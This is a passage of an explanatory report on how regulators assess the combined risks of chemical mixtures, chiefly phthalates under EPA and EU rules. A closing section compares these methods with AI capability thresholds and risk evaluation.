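Most experiments involve only two or three chemicals, but *Risk Characterization and Probabilistic Concentration–Response Modeling of Complex Environmental Mixtures* reports tests of 42, both individually and in specially designed mixtures. The researchers measured 47 responses across five types of human cell, including liver, heart and nerve cells. Every mixture had a significant effect, including those in which each chemical was at a concentration that would count as "low" or "safe".

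Dose addition was much more accurate than independent action, and its predictions were typically within a factor of ten of the concentration at which a mixture began to have an effect. The reviews used a stricter factor of two, and a mixture could be within a factor of ten of the prediction and still be synergistic by Cedergreen's definition. Some mixtures were far more active than either formula predicted. The researchers therefore recommend dose addition as a first approximation but want regulators to test mixtures directly.

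A change in cultured cells also does not necessarily mean that a person would become ill. The follow-up paper, *Cumulative Risk Meets Inter-Individual Variability* (Jang, Ford and colleagues, 2022), used cell data to study how much sensitivity to mixtures varies between people, which a test on one person's cells could not measure.

### How realistic are the mixtures?

Critics of this research rightly object that its exposures are often unrealistic. Researchers often choose chemicals because they expect them to act together, then mix them in proportions that give each one equal influence. Outside the laboratory, one or two chemicals may account for most of the danger. Only about 6% of the experiments that Martin and colleagues reviewed used concentrations relevant to the environment. In 2026, *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* reported that the frequency of synergy at such levels was still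 debated and that most reports of synergy involved higher doses.

Selection can also bias the results in the other direction. Cedergreen points out that laboratories usually test hardy species, which may be less vulnerable than many wild ones. Researchers' preference for testing pairs of chemicals they already suspect would make synergy look more common, but it doesn't explain the joint effects that dose addition predicts, because those occur without any special interaction.

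Some researchers have responded by starting with the chemicals found in people. In *Gestational exposure to an epidemiologically defined mixture of phthalates*, they gave mice four phthalate breakdown products in the proportions found in the urine of 194 pregnant women. The doses were 10, 100 and 500 times the women's levels, and the mice's offspring had abnormal reproductive organs. Tenfold is a narrow gap in toxicology. However, many of the effects did not rise steadily with the dose, which makes them harder to interpret. *From cohorts to molecules* used a similar approach with a mixture that a Swedish study of pregnant women had linked to problems in children's brain development.

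*EDC IMPACT* reports lower sperm counts in rats exposed before birth or early in life to mixtures based on human exposure. The harmful doses were less than 100 times those of the most exposed people, which concerned the researchers because the usual safety margin is 100-fold. They found no dose without an effect, so the true margin could be even smaller. These studies strengthen the case that realistic combinations can be harmful, but they used doses higher than most people encounter.

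### Two findings of different strength

There is strong evidence that chemicals can have a joint effect at doses where none has a detectable effect alone. Researchers have found this in yeast, algae, fish, rats and human cells. When the chemicals act alike, dose addition usually predicts the approximate size of the joint effect. The evidence is more mixed for chemicals that act differently, and their joint effects may be smaller. It is less certain how often this harms people at everyday exposures, because few experiments have used doses that low and the result depends on how many relevant chemicals a person encounters.

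Large synergy also occurs, but it is uncommon in the published experiments and found mostly in a few groups of chemicals, some with well-understood mechanisms. It is plausibly rare at everyday doses, but few studies have tested this directly.

Ordinary addition can matter more than synergy even when both are present. Suppose people are exposed to 20 similar chemicals, each at a tenth of its safe level, so that addition alone gives a hazard index of 2. An investigator who looked only for synergy might find that two of them strengthen each other fourfold, calculate an index of 0.8 for the pair, and conclude that it was safe. The other 18 chemicals would add 1.8 to the index without interacting.

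## Which chemicals should be assessed together, and what should be assumed without data?

A hazard index covers only the chemicals that assessors include in it. They first have to decide which chemicals belong together and what to assume about the many whose effects nobody has measured. Experiments on mixtures narrowed the disagreement about both decisions but didn't end it, because each decision depends on how much caution is justified as well as on the science.

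Manufacturers use phthalates, for example, to make plastics flexible. Phthalates also occur in cosmetics, food packaging and building materials, so most people take in several at once. When pregnant rats receive certain phthalates, their male pups can have undescended testes, a malformed penis, low sperm counts or infertility. Toxicologists call this set of effects phthalate syndrome.

### Structure, mechanism or outcome

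Grouping chemicals by structure is easiest because it requires only their formulas. But a group of all phthalates would include diisodecyl phthalate (DIDP), which does not cause the syndrome. It would also leave out vinclozolin and procymidone, two pesticides that act on the receptor for male hormones and can cause similar harm.

Grouping by mechanism, as the 1996 pesticide law required, worked well for the organophosphates. It is harder to apply here because some phthalates reduce the amount of testosterone a foetus makes, while other chemicals block the receptor through which the hormone acts. Assessors also disagree about how similar two mechanisms have to be. If they insist on identical molecular steps, few chemicals will qualify for any group.

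The third option is to group all chemicals that cause the same harm, even if they do so through different mechanisms. The National Research Council's *Phthalates and Cumulative Risk Assessment* recommended this approach in 2008, after EPA asked for advice on phthalates. Part of the argument was that reproductive tissue needs a hormone signal to develop normally, and it doesn't get that signal if the hormone is scarce or the receptor is blocked. The Council thought it unlikely that anyone could tell from the damage which of the two had happened.

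The other part was a set of experiments in which researchers gave animals mixtures of phthalates, mixtures of other anti-androgens, and mixtures of both. Dose addition predicted the results well in each case. The Council found no case in which independent action made a significantly different prediction and did better. If dose addition works across mechanisms, assessors don't need a shared mechanism to justify using it.

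The Council also rejected EPA's condition that the chemicals have parallel dose-response curves, which the phthalates didn't have. Parallel curves matter when assessors use one potency factor for each chemical at every dose, but the general formula for dose addition doesn't require them.

Suppose a pregnant woman's exposure to phthalates has a hazard index of 0.7, and her exposure to pesticides that block the androgen receptor has an index of 0.5. Separate assessments would find no problem because each index is below 1, but the joint index is 1.2. The Council warned that assessing phthalates without other anti-androgens "could seriously underestimate cumulative risk".

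Grouping by outcome also has a weakness, because it depends on researchers having looked for the outcome. In early studies, researchers gave phthalates to rats on days 6 to 15 of pregnancy, although sexual differentiation occurs on days 12 to 21. They then examined the foetuses just before birth, when the malformations are hard to see. A group based on those studies would have missed the harm that occurs at the lowest doses.

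It also requires more work. The Council expected to be asked where to begin with so many chemicals, and said the task was feasible. By 2008 the evidence favoured the Council's claim that the effects of chemicals with different mechanisms can add up, but how many chemicals EPA should search through is a question of resources.

### Six phthalates in one cup

EPA eventually adopted part of this advice. The *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis of Di(2-ethylhexyl) Phthalate (DEHP)* (December 2025) combines six phthalates that EPA was evaluating under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. EPA left out DIDP because it does not cause the syndrome. It acknowledged that other phthalates might belong in the group but did not evaluate them in this round. The choice of chemicals therefore depended partly on toxicology and partly on which ones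 EPA was already evaluating.

Other bodies have drawn it elsewhere.

| Body | Chemicals grouped |
|---|---|
| European Union, restriction proposal | 4 phthalates |
| EPA, 2025 | 6 phthalates |
| Health Canada, 2020 | 16 phthalates |
| National Research Council, 2008 | Phthalates and other anti-androgens |

In August 2025, scientists and clinicians asked EPA to add more chemicals to the group it assesses together. UCSF's *Comments from Scientists, Academics, and Clinicians on the Cumulative Risk Analysis* (2025) named several more phthalates and the pesticides vinclozolin and procymidone. EPA's method would have made it hard to add the pesticides, because it measured potency by how much each phthalate lowered testosterone production in foetal rats. A chemical that only blocks the androgen receptor would have a potency of zero.

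EPA had good reasons for using testosterone. It had comparable data for all six phthalates, and phthalates reduce testosterone at low doses. In an earlier analysis by the National Academies, the doses that reduced testosterone by 5% were 11 to 18 times lower than those that caused an equal change in a common physical sign of hormone disruption. But using a measure so well suited to phthalates makes it harder to compare them with other chemicals.

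The calculation uses dibutyl phthalate (DBP) as the reference chemical. The table shows EPA's exposure estimates for boys aged three to five at the 95th percentile, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. EPA calculated them from the breakdown products in the boys' urine, which reflect exposure from all sources, including food.

| Phthalate | Intake | Potency relative to DBP | Equivalent amount of DBP |
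|---|---|---|---|
| DBP | 2.02 | 1 | 2.02 |
| DEHP | 6.44 | 0.84 | 5.41 |
| Butyl benzyl phthalate (BBP) | 2.46 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| Diisobutyl phthalate (DIBP) | 2.12 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| Diisononyl phthalate (DINP) | 4.80 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Total | | | 10.8 |

The sixth phthalate, dicyclohexyl phthalate (DCHP), is missing because the national survey stopped measuring it after 2010, when few people had detectable amounts.

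EPA divided its starting dose for DBP, 2,100 micrograms, by the total to get a margin of 194. The target was a margin of at least 30, which corresponds to a limit of 70 micrograms of DBP a day. EPA calls this limit a "risk cup", and these boys' exposure filled 15.5% of it. The true figure may be lower, because adding the 95th percentiles treats the same boys as heavily exposed to all five chemicals.

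The choice of group may therefore make little difference to the conclusion for the general population. Chemicals outside the group would have to contribute more than five times as much as the five phthalates to fill the boys' risk cup. The choice matters more for people whose risk cup is already nearly full, such as some workers.

For workers, EPA took the exposure to one phthalate from a particular use and added general background exposure to the others. If a use alone gives a woman a margin of 31, background exposure at the 95th percentile reduces it to 29.5, which is below the target. A margin of 35 would fall to 33, still above the target. This method leaves out workers who handle two phthalates in the same job. The scientists who wrote to EPA wanted it to model such cases, but EPA replied that credible scenarios would be "laborious" to build, if the available data allowed them at all.

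### How potent is each member of the group?

People who agree on which chemicals to group can still disagree on how much each one counts. EPA considered two scales of potency. One used the testosterone data for every phthalate, while the other used the starting dose from each phthalate's own risk assessment, which could rest on a different reproductive effect. BBP is about half as potent as DBP on the first scale and about a sixth as potent on the second.

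Worked examples from EPA's draft, included in the comments UCSF published, show how much the choice of scale matters. With a target margin of 30, DCHP failed on the testosterone scale (29) but passed on the other (51), while DEHP passed on the testosterone scale (46) but failed on the other (21).

In the final version, EPA used the individual starting doses for both. For DCHP, it argued that the starting dose was based on six studies, several of them at low doses, while the testosterone estimate was based on three studies at high doses. The commenting scientists objected that EPA was not justified in using a less protective value than the testosterone data supported. They would have replaced the testosterone figure only when the alternative was stricter.

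EPA made a scientific argument about which estimate was more accurate. The scientists also raised scientific objections, including to EPA's reliance on no-effect levels. But always choosing the stricter of two uncertain estimates is a policy of caution, and it tends to make the total for several chemicals too high.

Industry had complained about such caution a decade earlier. ExxonMobil Biomedical Sciences (2014), part of a company that makes phthalates, reviewed the work of an expert panel advising the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. It called the panel's method "excessively conservative" and opposed its recommendation to keep a restriction on DINP. The evidence on DINP is less consistent than for the other phthalates, and studies have not found a significant increase in penile malformations. Most of EPA's advisers still thought it belonged in the group as a weaker member. Leaving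 DINP out would make a difference because people take in a lot of it. Among women of reproductive age, it accounts for a third of the potency-weighted total at the 95th percentile.

In January 2026, EPA announced its final decisions on five of the phthalates, including DCHP and DEHP. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates*, EPA found that all five pose an unreasonable risk because of specific uses, and the law now requires it to act. EPA found no such risk to consumers or the general population from the uses it evaluated, which exclude food, cosmetics and medical devices. The joint calculation informed these decisions, but EPA still had to judge each phthalate separately.

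The grouping question has since come up again for food packaging. According to the consultancy TRC, the Food and Drug Administration announced a scientific evaluation on 27 May 2026 to determine whether to group eight phthalates.

### When nobody knows the mechanism

Phthalates are unusually well studied. For most combinations of industrial chemicals, nobody knows whether the ingredients act alike, so regulators must rely on an assumption.

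In a joint opinion, three scientific committees that advised the European Commission preferred dose addition to independent action when the mechanisms are unknown, though they did not claim that most chemicals act alike. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the preliminary opinion concerning Toxicity and Assessment* records that the committees adopted the opinion separately between 22 November and 14 December 2011. According to a summary by GreenFacts, they saw no evidence of significant joint toxicity from dissimilar chemicals at doses that truly have no effect, but added that the "no-effect" levels found in experiments do not always have zero effect.

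The preference for dose addition makes sense because people may be harmed if a regulator wrongly assumes that chemicals act separately, whereas wrongly assuming dose addition makes the limits stricter than necessary. In theory, they could be too strict by a factor as large as the number of chemicals.

In practice, the second mistake is usually much smaller. The committees noted that three or four chemicals typically account for 90% of a mixture's potency, as GreenFacts also reports. If four chemicals account for 90%, the largest must account for at least 22.5%. The hazard index is then at most about 4.4 times the largest single ratio (1/0.225), even in a mixture of a hundred chemicals.

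The opinion therefore made a scientific claim about how mixtures behave and recommended a cautious default for cases where data were missing. Under this default, a company that wants to use the more lenient formula has to show that the chemicals act differently, whereas the opposite default would require a regulator to show that they act alike. The Commission issued a policy statement on mixtures in 2012 and said that it drew heavily on the opinion (European Commission, 2012).

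### Dividing every limit by the same number

Dose addition still requires a list of the chemicals that people encounter together. A company registering a solvent under REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, can't know what else its customers will breathe or eat. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission announced a mixture assessment factor to address this problem. Regulators would divide the safe level of each chemical by a fixed number to leave room for all the others. With a factor of 5, a safe level of 10 milligrams would become 2 milligrams.

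Proposals for setting the value differ widely. *Chemical Mixtures in the EU Population* describes the most protective choice, which is to set it to the number of chemicals in the mixture. If ten chemicals each stay below a tenth of their safe levels, the hazard index can't exceed 1. This is stricter than most real mixtures require, because usually only a few chemicals contribute much to the index. Other researchers have suggested using the maximum cumulative ratio. A more recent method, the "ceiling", sets a cap that affects only the chemicals contributing most.

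An invented mixture of ten chemicals illustrates these choices. One is at 0.8 of its safe level, another is at 0.4, and the other eight are at 0.05 each. Each chemical passes on its own, but the hazard index is 1.6, twice the largest ratio, so the maximum cumulative ratio is 2. The table shows what happens if companies reduce exposure only where a chemical exceeds its new limit.

| Factor | Basis | Highest ratio allowed | Chemicals to reduce | Index afterwards |
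|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No factor | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | Maximum cumulative ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 3.3 | Ceiling | 0.3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Number of chemicals | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 |

A factor of 2 isn't enough, because it only requires a cut in exposure to the worst chemical. A factor of 10 works but requires an 88% cut in exposure to that chemical, when about 63% would be enough if exposure to the second chemical also fell by a quarter. The eight minor chemicals don't have to change in any of these cases. SCI's *Chemicals regulation* (2025) reports that researchers who support a factor similarly argue that it would not penalise makers of low-risk chemicals.

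Regulators have to choose the factor before they know the mixture, so the same factor can be too strict for one mixture and too weak for another. For example, if people encountered ten chemicals at 0.3 each, a factor of 3.3 would require no changes and leave the index at 3. The factor also makes no specific allowance for synergy, although synergy is uncommon in the published experiments.

Researchers in an EU project planned to collect better evidence for the choice. *Mixture Risk Assessment of Complex Real-Life Mixtures* describes theoretical case studies of chemicals that may damage reproduction or the developing brain. The researchers would identify which chemicals account for most of the risk, check whether existing safety margins are large enough, and recommend factors for particular cases. The results might show that no single value suits all chemicals.

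### The case for a crude rule

Supporters accept that the factor is crude. *Statement on advancing the assessment of chemical mixtures and their risks* presents it as an intermediate measure that regulators could introduce fairly quickly. It argues that there are too many possible mixtures to test and that considerable uncertainty will last for decades, so regulators will have to make decisions before the science is settled.

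Swedish researchers led a campaign for the mixture assessment factor in 2025. More than 20 scientists sent an open letter to the Commission's president on 26 May, and it had over 250 signatories by 25 June (Food Packaging Forum, *Scientists call to address chemical mixtures in REACH revision*, 2025). Christina Rudén of Stockholm University sent a version to the Commission and national environment ministers on behalf of 250 scientists (*European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor*, 2025). Her colleague Ågerstrand argued in *The Science Is Clear* (2025) that the commitment was scientifically well founded because exposure to complex mixtures is normal.

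That evidence supports doing something about mixtures, but it doesn't settle how large the factor should be. It also can't show that a general factor is better than assessing the most worrying combinations in detail. That depends on how long the detailed work would take and what happens in the meantime.

### The case for targeted assessment

Some toxicologists think the current system already protects people in most cases. *An approach for mixture testing and prioritization based on common kinetic groups* points out that a mixture can cause harm only if people encounter the chemicals together and at high enough doses. It argues that this is why few cases of mixture toxicity are known and why single-chemical assessments are usually cautious enough. It proposes using kinetics, or how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes chemicals, to decide which mixtures to test, rather than tightening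 every limit.

This could be a good way to find synergy, since some of the best-understood cases occur when one chemical slows the breakdown of another. The small number of known cases is weaker evidence, because a slight fall in fertility across a population would be hard to trace to a mixture. The small number could mean either that there is little harm or that nobody has been able to detect it.

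The claim that exposures are low also supports the case for a factor. If most chemicals are at a hundredth of their safe levels, even a factor of 10 would leave them well within the new limits. Companies would have to redo some paperwork but would not have to reduce exposures much. The factor would be expensive mainly for chemicals already close to their limits, which are also the ones most likely to push a mixture above a safe level.

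Existing law allows some targeted action. The *Statement on advancing the assessment of chemical mixtures and their risks* cites the European proposal to restrict four phthalates as a group, and supports more frequent use of such powers. Restricting a group avoids tightening limits on unrelated chemicals. But someone must first identify the group and show that people are exposed to it, which can take years, as it did for the organophosphates.

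The European chemical industry association, Cefic, also favours regulation based on analysed risk. In February 2025, it published a ten-point plan to simplify REACH that, according to the flame-retardant industry group pinfa, called for assessing risk and not only hazard. The Commission then considered applying the mixture factor only to chemicals sold in high volumes. *Too little, too late*, by the environmental campaign network EEB, said this followed Cefic's demands and would abandon the promise to reflect real exposures.

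Volume is a poor guide to risk, although a volume limit would reduce the number of companies affected, and people are more likely to encounter chemicals made in bulk. Urine measurements suggest that women with high exposure to the five phthalates take in nine times as much DINP as DBP by weight, but DINP contributes only about twice as much to the total once potency is included. A chemical made in small volumes but with a very low safe level could use up much of the acceptable combined exposure and still be exempt from the factor.

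EEB also says that, by Cefic's own figures, REACH accounts for less than 3% of the industry's regulatory costs. That is a fair reply to complaints about REACH as a whole, but the law's current cost is weak evidence of how much a new factor would add.

### The proposal in 2026

A revision of REACH was supposed to introduce the factor, but the Commission has dropped it. The Commission had postponed the revision several times, and its internal scrutiny board rejected a first version on 26 September 2025. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not propose a revision. Roswall said that reopening the law would be wrong when businesses needed certainty and predictability.

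pinfa concluded that the mixture factor was among several proposals that were abandoned or postponed for now. A Dutch parliamentary report, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, had listed the factor as a possible improvement to REACH but judged the politics less favourable than for other changes.

Roswall's stated reason was about the cost of changing the law, so it would apply even if every toxicologist agreed on the right factor. The scientific work is continuing separately. On 23 February 2026, the Commission published a mandate for the SCHEER committee to write a revised opinion on mixtures (European Commission's *SCHEER*, 2026). According to *Assessment of chemical mixtures*, from the trade publication CosmeticOBS, the Commission wants the 2011 opinion updated because mixtures have since become a central issue in chemical policy and people are always exposed to more than one chemical.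 A new opinion could change the recommended default but would not by itself change companies' legal duties under REACH.

### Can an assessment include poverty?

At its broadest, the grouping dispute is about whether to include non-chemical stressors, such as poverty, poor housing and chronic stress. The scientists who wrote to EPA about phthalates asked it to include them. *Cumulative Risk Evaluation of Phthalates Under TSCA* proposes a method that extends the 2008 recommendation by grouping chemical and non-chemical stressors that contribute to the same harmful outcome.

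Poverty could increase risk by exposing people to more of a chemical or by making the same dose more harmful to them. EPA examined exposure by comparing phthalate intake among women above and below the poverty line and found no statistically significant difference. It also found none by race, although the estimate for Black women at the 95th percentile was 5.16 micrograms of DBP equivalent, compared with 3.55 for all women. The margin at 5.16 micrograms was still 407. EPA's advisers warned that a survey of about 5,000 people a year could not represent small groups with unusually high exposure.

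None of this tests whether poverty makes people more sensitive, because urine samples measure what people took in, not how much it harmed them. If researchers found such an effect, EPA couldn't add poverty to a hazard index like another phthalate, because poverty has no dose and no safe level to divide it by. EPA could instead raise the target margin for the total, for example from 30 to 60 if stress made a group twice as sensitive. For the boys in the earlier table, the cup would then be 31% full instead of 15.5%.

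*Cumulative Risk Evaluation of Phthalates Under TSCA* also recommends changing how EPA interprets hazard indices and margins when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The hard scientific question is how large the adjustment should be. EPA's target already includes an allowance for people who are more sensitive than average, so a further factor for poverty might count some of the same differences twice, or it might be too small if the original allowance did not cover people under severe social stress.

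An assessor can also start with a place instead of a chemical and ask what is harming the people who live there. The Environmental Working Group's *Comments to NRC Committee on the Health Risks of Phthalates* (2007) quotes a 2003 passage in which EPA described its cumulative risk framework as a step towards this community-based approach. A community assessment might find that better housing would improve health more than a tighter limit on DBP, but EPA's chemicals office can only restrict the chemical, not improve the housing. Tightening the limit to protect people whom poverty has made more vulnerable would make manufacturers and their customers pay for part of a problem they did not cause, while keeping the current limit would leave those people at higher risk than others from the same product.

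## Where does the comparison with chemicals hold for AI, and where does it fail?

Chemical regulators limited exposures separately for decades before they started adding them up. AI evaluators could adopt that method, or only learn from the warnings that led to it. Most people who compare AI with hazardous substances worry instead that society will come to depend on a useful product before anyone understands its harms.

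### Asbestos, plastics and forever chemicals

In a 2019 article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning to asbestos. Both end up everywhere without anyone deciding to install them, and they may be too hard to remove by the time people regret it. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* similarly compares AI to plastics, which had spread through the economy long before scientists noticed debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972.

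Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) makes the most developed argument of this kind. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found signs that low doses of PFAS enlarged rats' livers, and later found evidence linking PFAS to birth defects and prostate cancer. The company suppressed the evidence. By the time public research caught up, PFAS were in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. Bogen expects some harms from AI to build up in the same way, from many small exposures, and thinks it will be nearly impossible to identify the individuals affected. For example, a hiring system that always ranks certain candidates slightly lower can do as much damage over time as one that rejects people outright, but it is harder to spot.

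Bogen focuses mainly on how US regulators dealt with such harms. In the 1970s, better instruments began to detect chemicals at a few parts per billion, and agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different statistical assumptions. The Red Book gave the agencies a common vocabulary but didn't end the arguments. Bogen expects that better measurement will likewise inform disputes over AI policy but not resolve them.

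The essay also describes where the comparison fails. The number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably limited, while the number of AI models keeps growing, and a minor change to a model can alter how safe it is. Restricting a system that produces information also raises questions of free expression that don't arise for industrial chemicals.

Other writers borrow particular tools. According to the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias want public registries where people can report harm from technology, as they do for polluted waterways. They also admire "green chemistry" lists, in which an independent body ranks products by their potential for harm. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020), describes how the REACH principle of "no data no market" might apply to uses of AI such as facial recognition. Companies would register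 their systems, test them by agreed methods, and share data and costs, as makers of the same chemical do. The post acknowledges that few uses may have similar enough data needs for this to work.

Some authors are more cautious about the comparison. The AI Now Institute (2024) examined US drug regulation as a source of lessons for AI, not a road map. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes risk regulation as a legal transplant that brings "policy baggage" from other fields. Risk regulation works best on harms that regulators can count. An agency can set an acceptable level for a toxic chemical more easily than it can make sure that an AI system is fair.

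Kaminski also warns that legal tools with the same name can work very differently. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, US agencies developed heavily quantitative risk regulation, whereas under "enterprise risk management" a company manages its own risks. Frontier safety frameworks are much closer to enterprise risk management. Even if a developer copied EPA's calculations exactly, the public would still lack an agency with EPA's power to restrict a product.

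### What would count as a dose?

These comparisons mostly concern harm that is slow or hard to measure. Applying the methods for chemical mixtures to AI requires a more specific comparison, because those methods start from substances, doses and safe levels. The table lists the closest matches in AI.

| Chemicals | Nearest match in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | A capability, or a whole model | Loosely; the choice changes what counts as a mixture |
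| Dose | Level of capability, or amount of use | Poorly; neither adds up like milligrams |
| Potency | None | No known rate of exchange between domains |
| Exposure | Who can use the model, with which tools and safeguards | Well |
| No-effect level | Capability at which tests find no uplift | Well, including its weaknesses |
| Safe level | Capability threshold | Partly; it has no comparable safety margin |
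| Shared outcome | Deaths, injuries or financial loss | Well |

Every model is already a mixture if each capability counts as a chemical. If the whole model counts as one chemical, mixtures arise only when someone uses several models, and the threat domains are like the organs that a chemical can damage. Regulators can protect every organ at once by lowering the dose of a chemical, but developers have no equivalent way to reduce all of a model's capabilities, because they can train it to be worse at hacking and leave its knowledge of biology untouched.

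The concept of dose applies less well to AI. Ten people who share 10 milligrams of a poison get 1 milligram each, but ten people who share a working recipe for it each have the whole recipe. How much people use a model is therefore a poor measure of danger, since one good answer may add more danger than a thousand ordinary ones.

The comparison holds better for exposure, because risk usually falls when fewer people have access. Zittrain's worry that AI, like asbestos, could be hard to remove applies most directly to models that people have downloaded or built into other products. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

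A capability threshold is much closer to the point of harm than a chemical's safe level is, though the two look similar. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons. A chemical's safe level is usually about a hundredth of a no-effect dose, so four similar chemicals at 95% of their limits still add up to only about a twenty-sixth of that dose. A model just below four capability thresholds has no comparable safety margin. The first pesticide assessments found combined exposures acceptable partly because of such margins, so they offer little reassurance about AI.

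### Where the comparison holds

The strongest point in favour of the comparison is that separate limits on each hazard do not cap the total risk. This is a matter of arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on AI models resembling chemicals. It requires only that a model can pass every test and still add some risk.

A result below the threshold can also mean that nobody detected the ability, much as a no-effect level can hide a real effect. In *Intelligence Testing*, an interview in Asterisk, AI evaluators were asked how confident they were that a model lacked an ability they had tried and failed to bring out. "Not very," one replied. Toxicologists can reduce this doubt by testing more animals. Repeating an AI test gives a better estimate of how the model behaves under that test's instructions, but a user may later find instructions that bring out the ability.

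Toxicologists also have untreated animals for comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect the equivalent for AI, attacks carried out without it, to become scarce as attackers build AI into their ordinary work. That would make it harder to find out how often attacks succeed without AI, and experiments with recruited participants may be the only way to measure uplift.

Grouping hazards by outcome would be useful for AI too. The National Research Council grouped phthalates with chemicals from other families that cause the same malformations. AI hazards from different threat domains could likewise be grouped by the harm they cause. California's Senate Bill 53 already does this in part. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

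As with phthalates, it is hard to know what to look for. Cybersecurity specialists have a shared catalogue of the steps in an attack, called MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control, so an assessor working backwards from 50 deaths would have a good catalogue of steps for only one domain.

The chemical comparison is also a warning about default assumptions. Bogen concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", and uses radiation as the main example. Since the 1950s, regulators have assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small the dose. If 100 units of radiation give cancer to one person in a hundred, this assumption implies that one unit would cause about 100 cases among a million people. If doses below two units are harmless, one unit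 would cause none. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the proportional assumption and adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. According to Bogen, the order cited no supporting evidence and did not respond to any new data on cancer.

AI evaluations also have influential defaults. If Meta's screening test for cyberattack allowed a hundred attempts instead of ten, a model would need to succeed on only 1.4% of attempts to reach the 75% bar, down from about 13%. For combined hazards, the most important default may be the assumption that a threshold in one domain stays correct regardless of what the model can do in the others.

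### Why test scores can't simply be added

Dose addition requires a fixed ratio at which one chemical can substitute for another. For AI, nobody knows how much skill at persuasion makes up for a given lack of skill at hacking, and the amount would also depend on the target. A persuasive message can help an attacker a great deal against a company with careless staff, but it doesn't help against an unattended pumping station.

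A hazard index for AI would also depend on how the evaluator expresses test scores. Suppose a model takes a cybersecurity test and a biology test, each with a limit of 80%. The evaluator divides each score by its limit and adds the results, as in a hazard index for chemicals. The evaluator could just as reasonably express the scores as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Each limit would then be 4, and the same test answers could give a different total.

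| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity score | 70% | 50% |
| Biology score | 20% | 45% |
| Index using percentages | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Index using odds | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Both models exceed 1 and B looks slightly worse if the evaluator uses percentages, but with odds both are well below 1 and A looks worse. Neither choice is a mistake, because a test score isn't a quantity of danger. Separate limits avoid this problem, since both models stay below 80% on both tests however the evaluator writes the scores. Toxicologists avoid it because 5 milligrams added to 5 milligrams makes 10, so they can't use the square of the weight instead.

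AI developers have recently been debating a common measure of general ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate for one such measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures but pointed out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

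A given perplexity also corresponds to more capability over time, as if a milligram of a pesticide became more toxic every year. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose about half as fast over time as they did for the best open models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%).

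Even a perfectly stable measure of general ability would be more like the total weight of a mixture than its toxicity. It could show that one model is more capable than another, but not how much hacking skill is as dangerous as a given amount of biological knowledge.

A better common unit is the harm itself. Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks, and that assessors need to model the steps from a capability to the damage. The result could be a yearly probability of catastrophe or an expected loss. Either measure means the same thing in every domain, so assessors can combine the figures. However, small changes in the assumptions can produce large changes in the estimates. Assessors also can't check their forecasts against catastrophes that haven't happened, whereas toxicologists can test a chemical mixture on rats.

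### Chains of steps, and targets that move

A hazard index would also mislead evaluators because it adds ratios, while many AI attacks are chains of steps whose probabilities multiply. A model at 90%, 90% and 0% of the thresholds for three abilities has an index of 1.8, but it doesn't make an attack possible if the attackers need all three abilities and can't supply the third themselves. In a chemical mixture, the absence of a third chemical doesn't remove the hazard from the other two.

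For a single plan, logarithms can turn the multiplication back into a sum, which gives a kind of hazard index. Suppose a developer will accept a model that makes a given attack up to ten times as likely to succeed. A tenfold gain uses the whole allowance, and a threefold gain at one step uses 0.48 of it (the base-10 logarithm of 3). Threefold gains at two steps use 0.95, which is within the limit, but at three steps they use 1.43 and exceed it (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). This method works only if the steps are independent and someone has measured the gain at each one. Each plan also needs its own sum, because skill at persuasion might triple the chance of getting a password in one attack and add nothing to another that involves no employees.

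Ordinary addition still works for some AI harms, such as unlikely and unrelated catastrophes, or incidents that compete for the same investigators.

Chemicals also stay the same while they are being assessed, as the organophosphates did during EPA's ten-year assessment. Matias told the University of Cambridge that technology products change daily or weekly, so research can be out of date before it is complete. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. By the time a ten-year assessment of how today's models combine was finished, hardly anyone would still be using those models.

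Bodies can adapt to some poisons but can't use them to repair themselves, whereas people targeted with AI can also use it to improve their defences. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defences, although attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other. Suppose a new model lets attackers make twice as many attempts, but also helps defenders fix flaws fast enough to cut the success rate by two-thirds. Successful attacks would fall by a third, even though the model scores higher on hacking tests than its predecessor.

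### Why rare synergy among chemicals is no guide to AI

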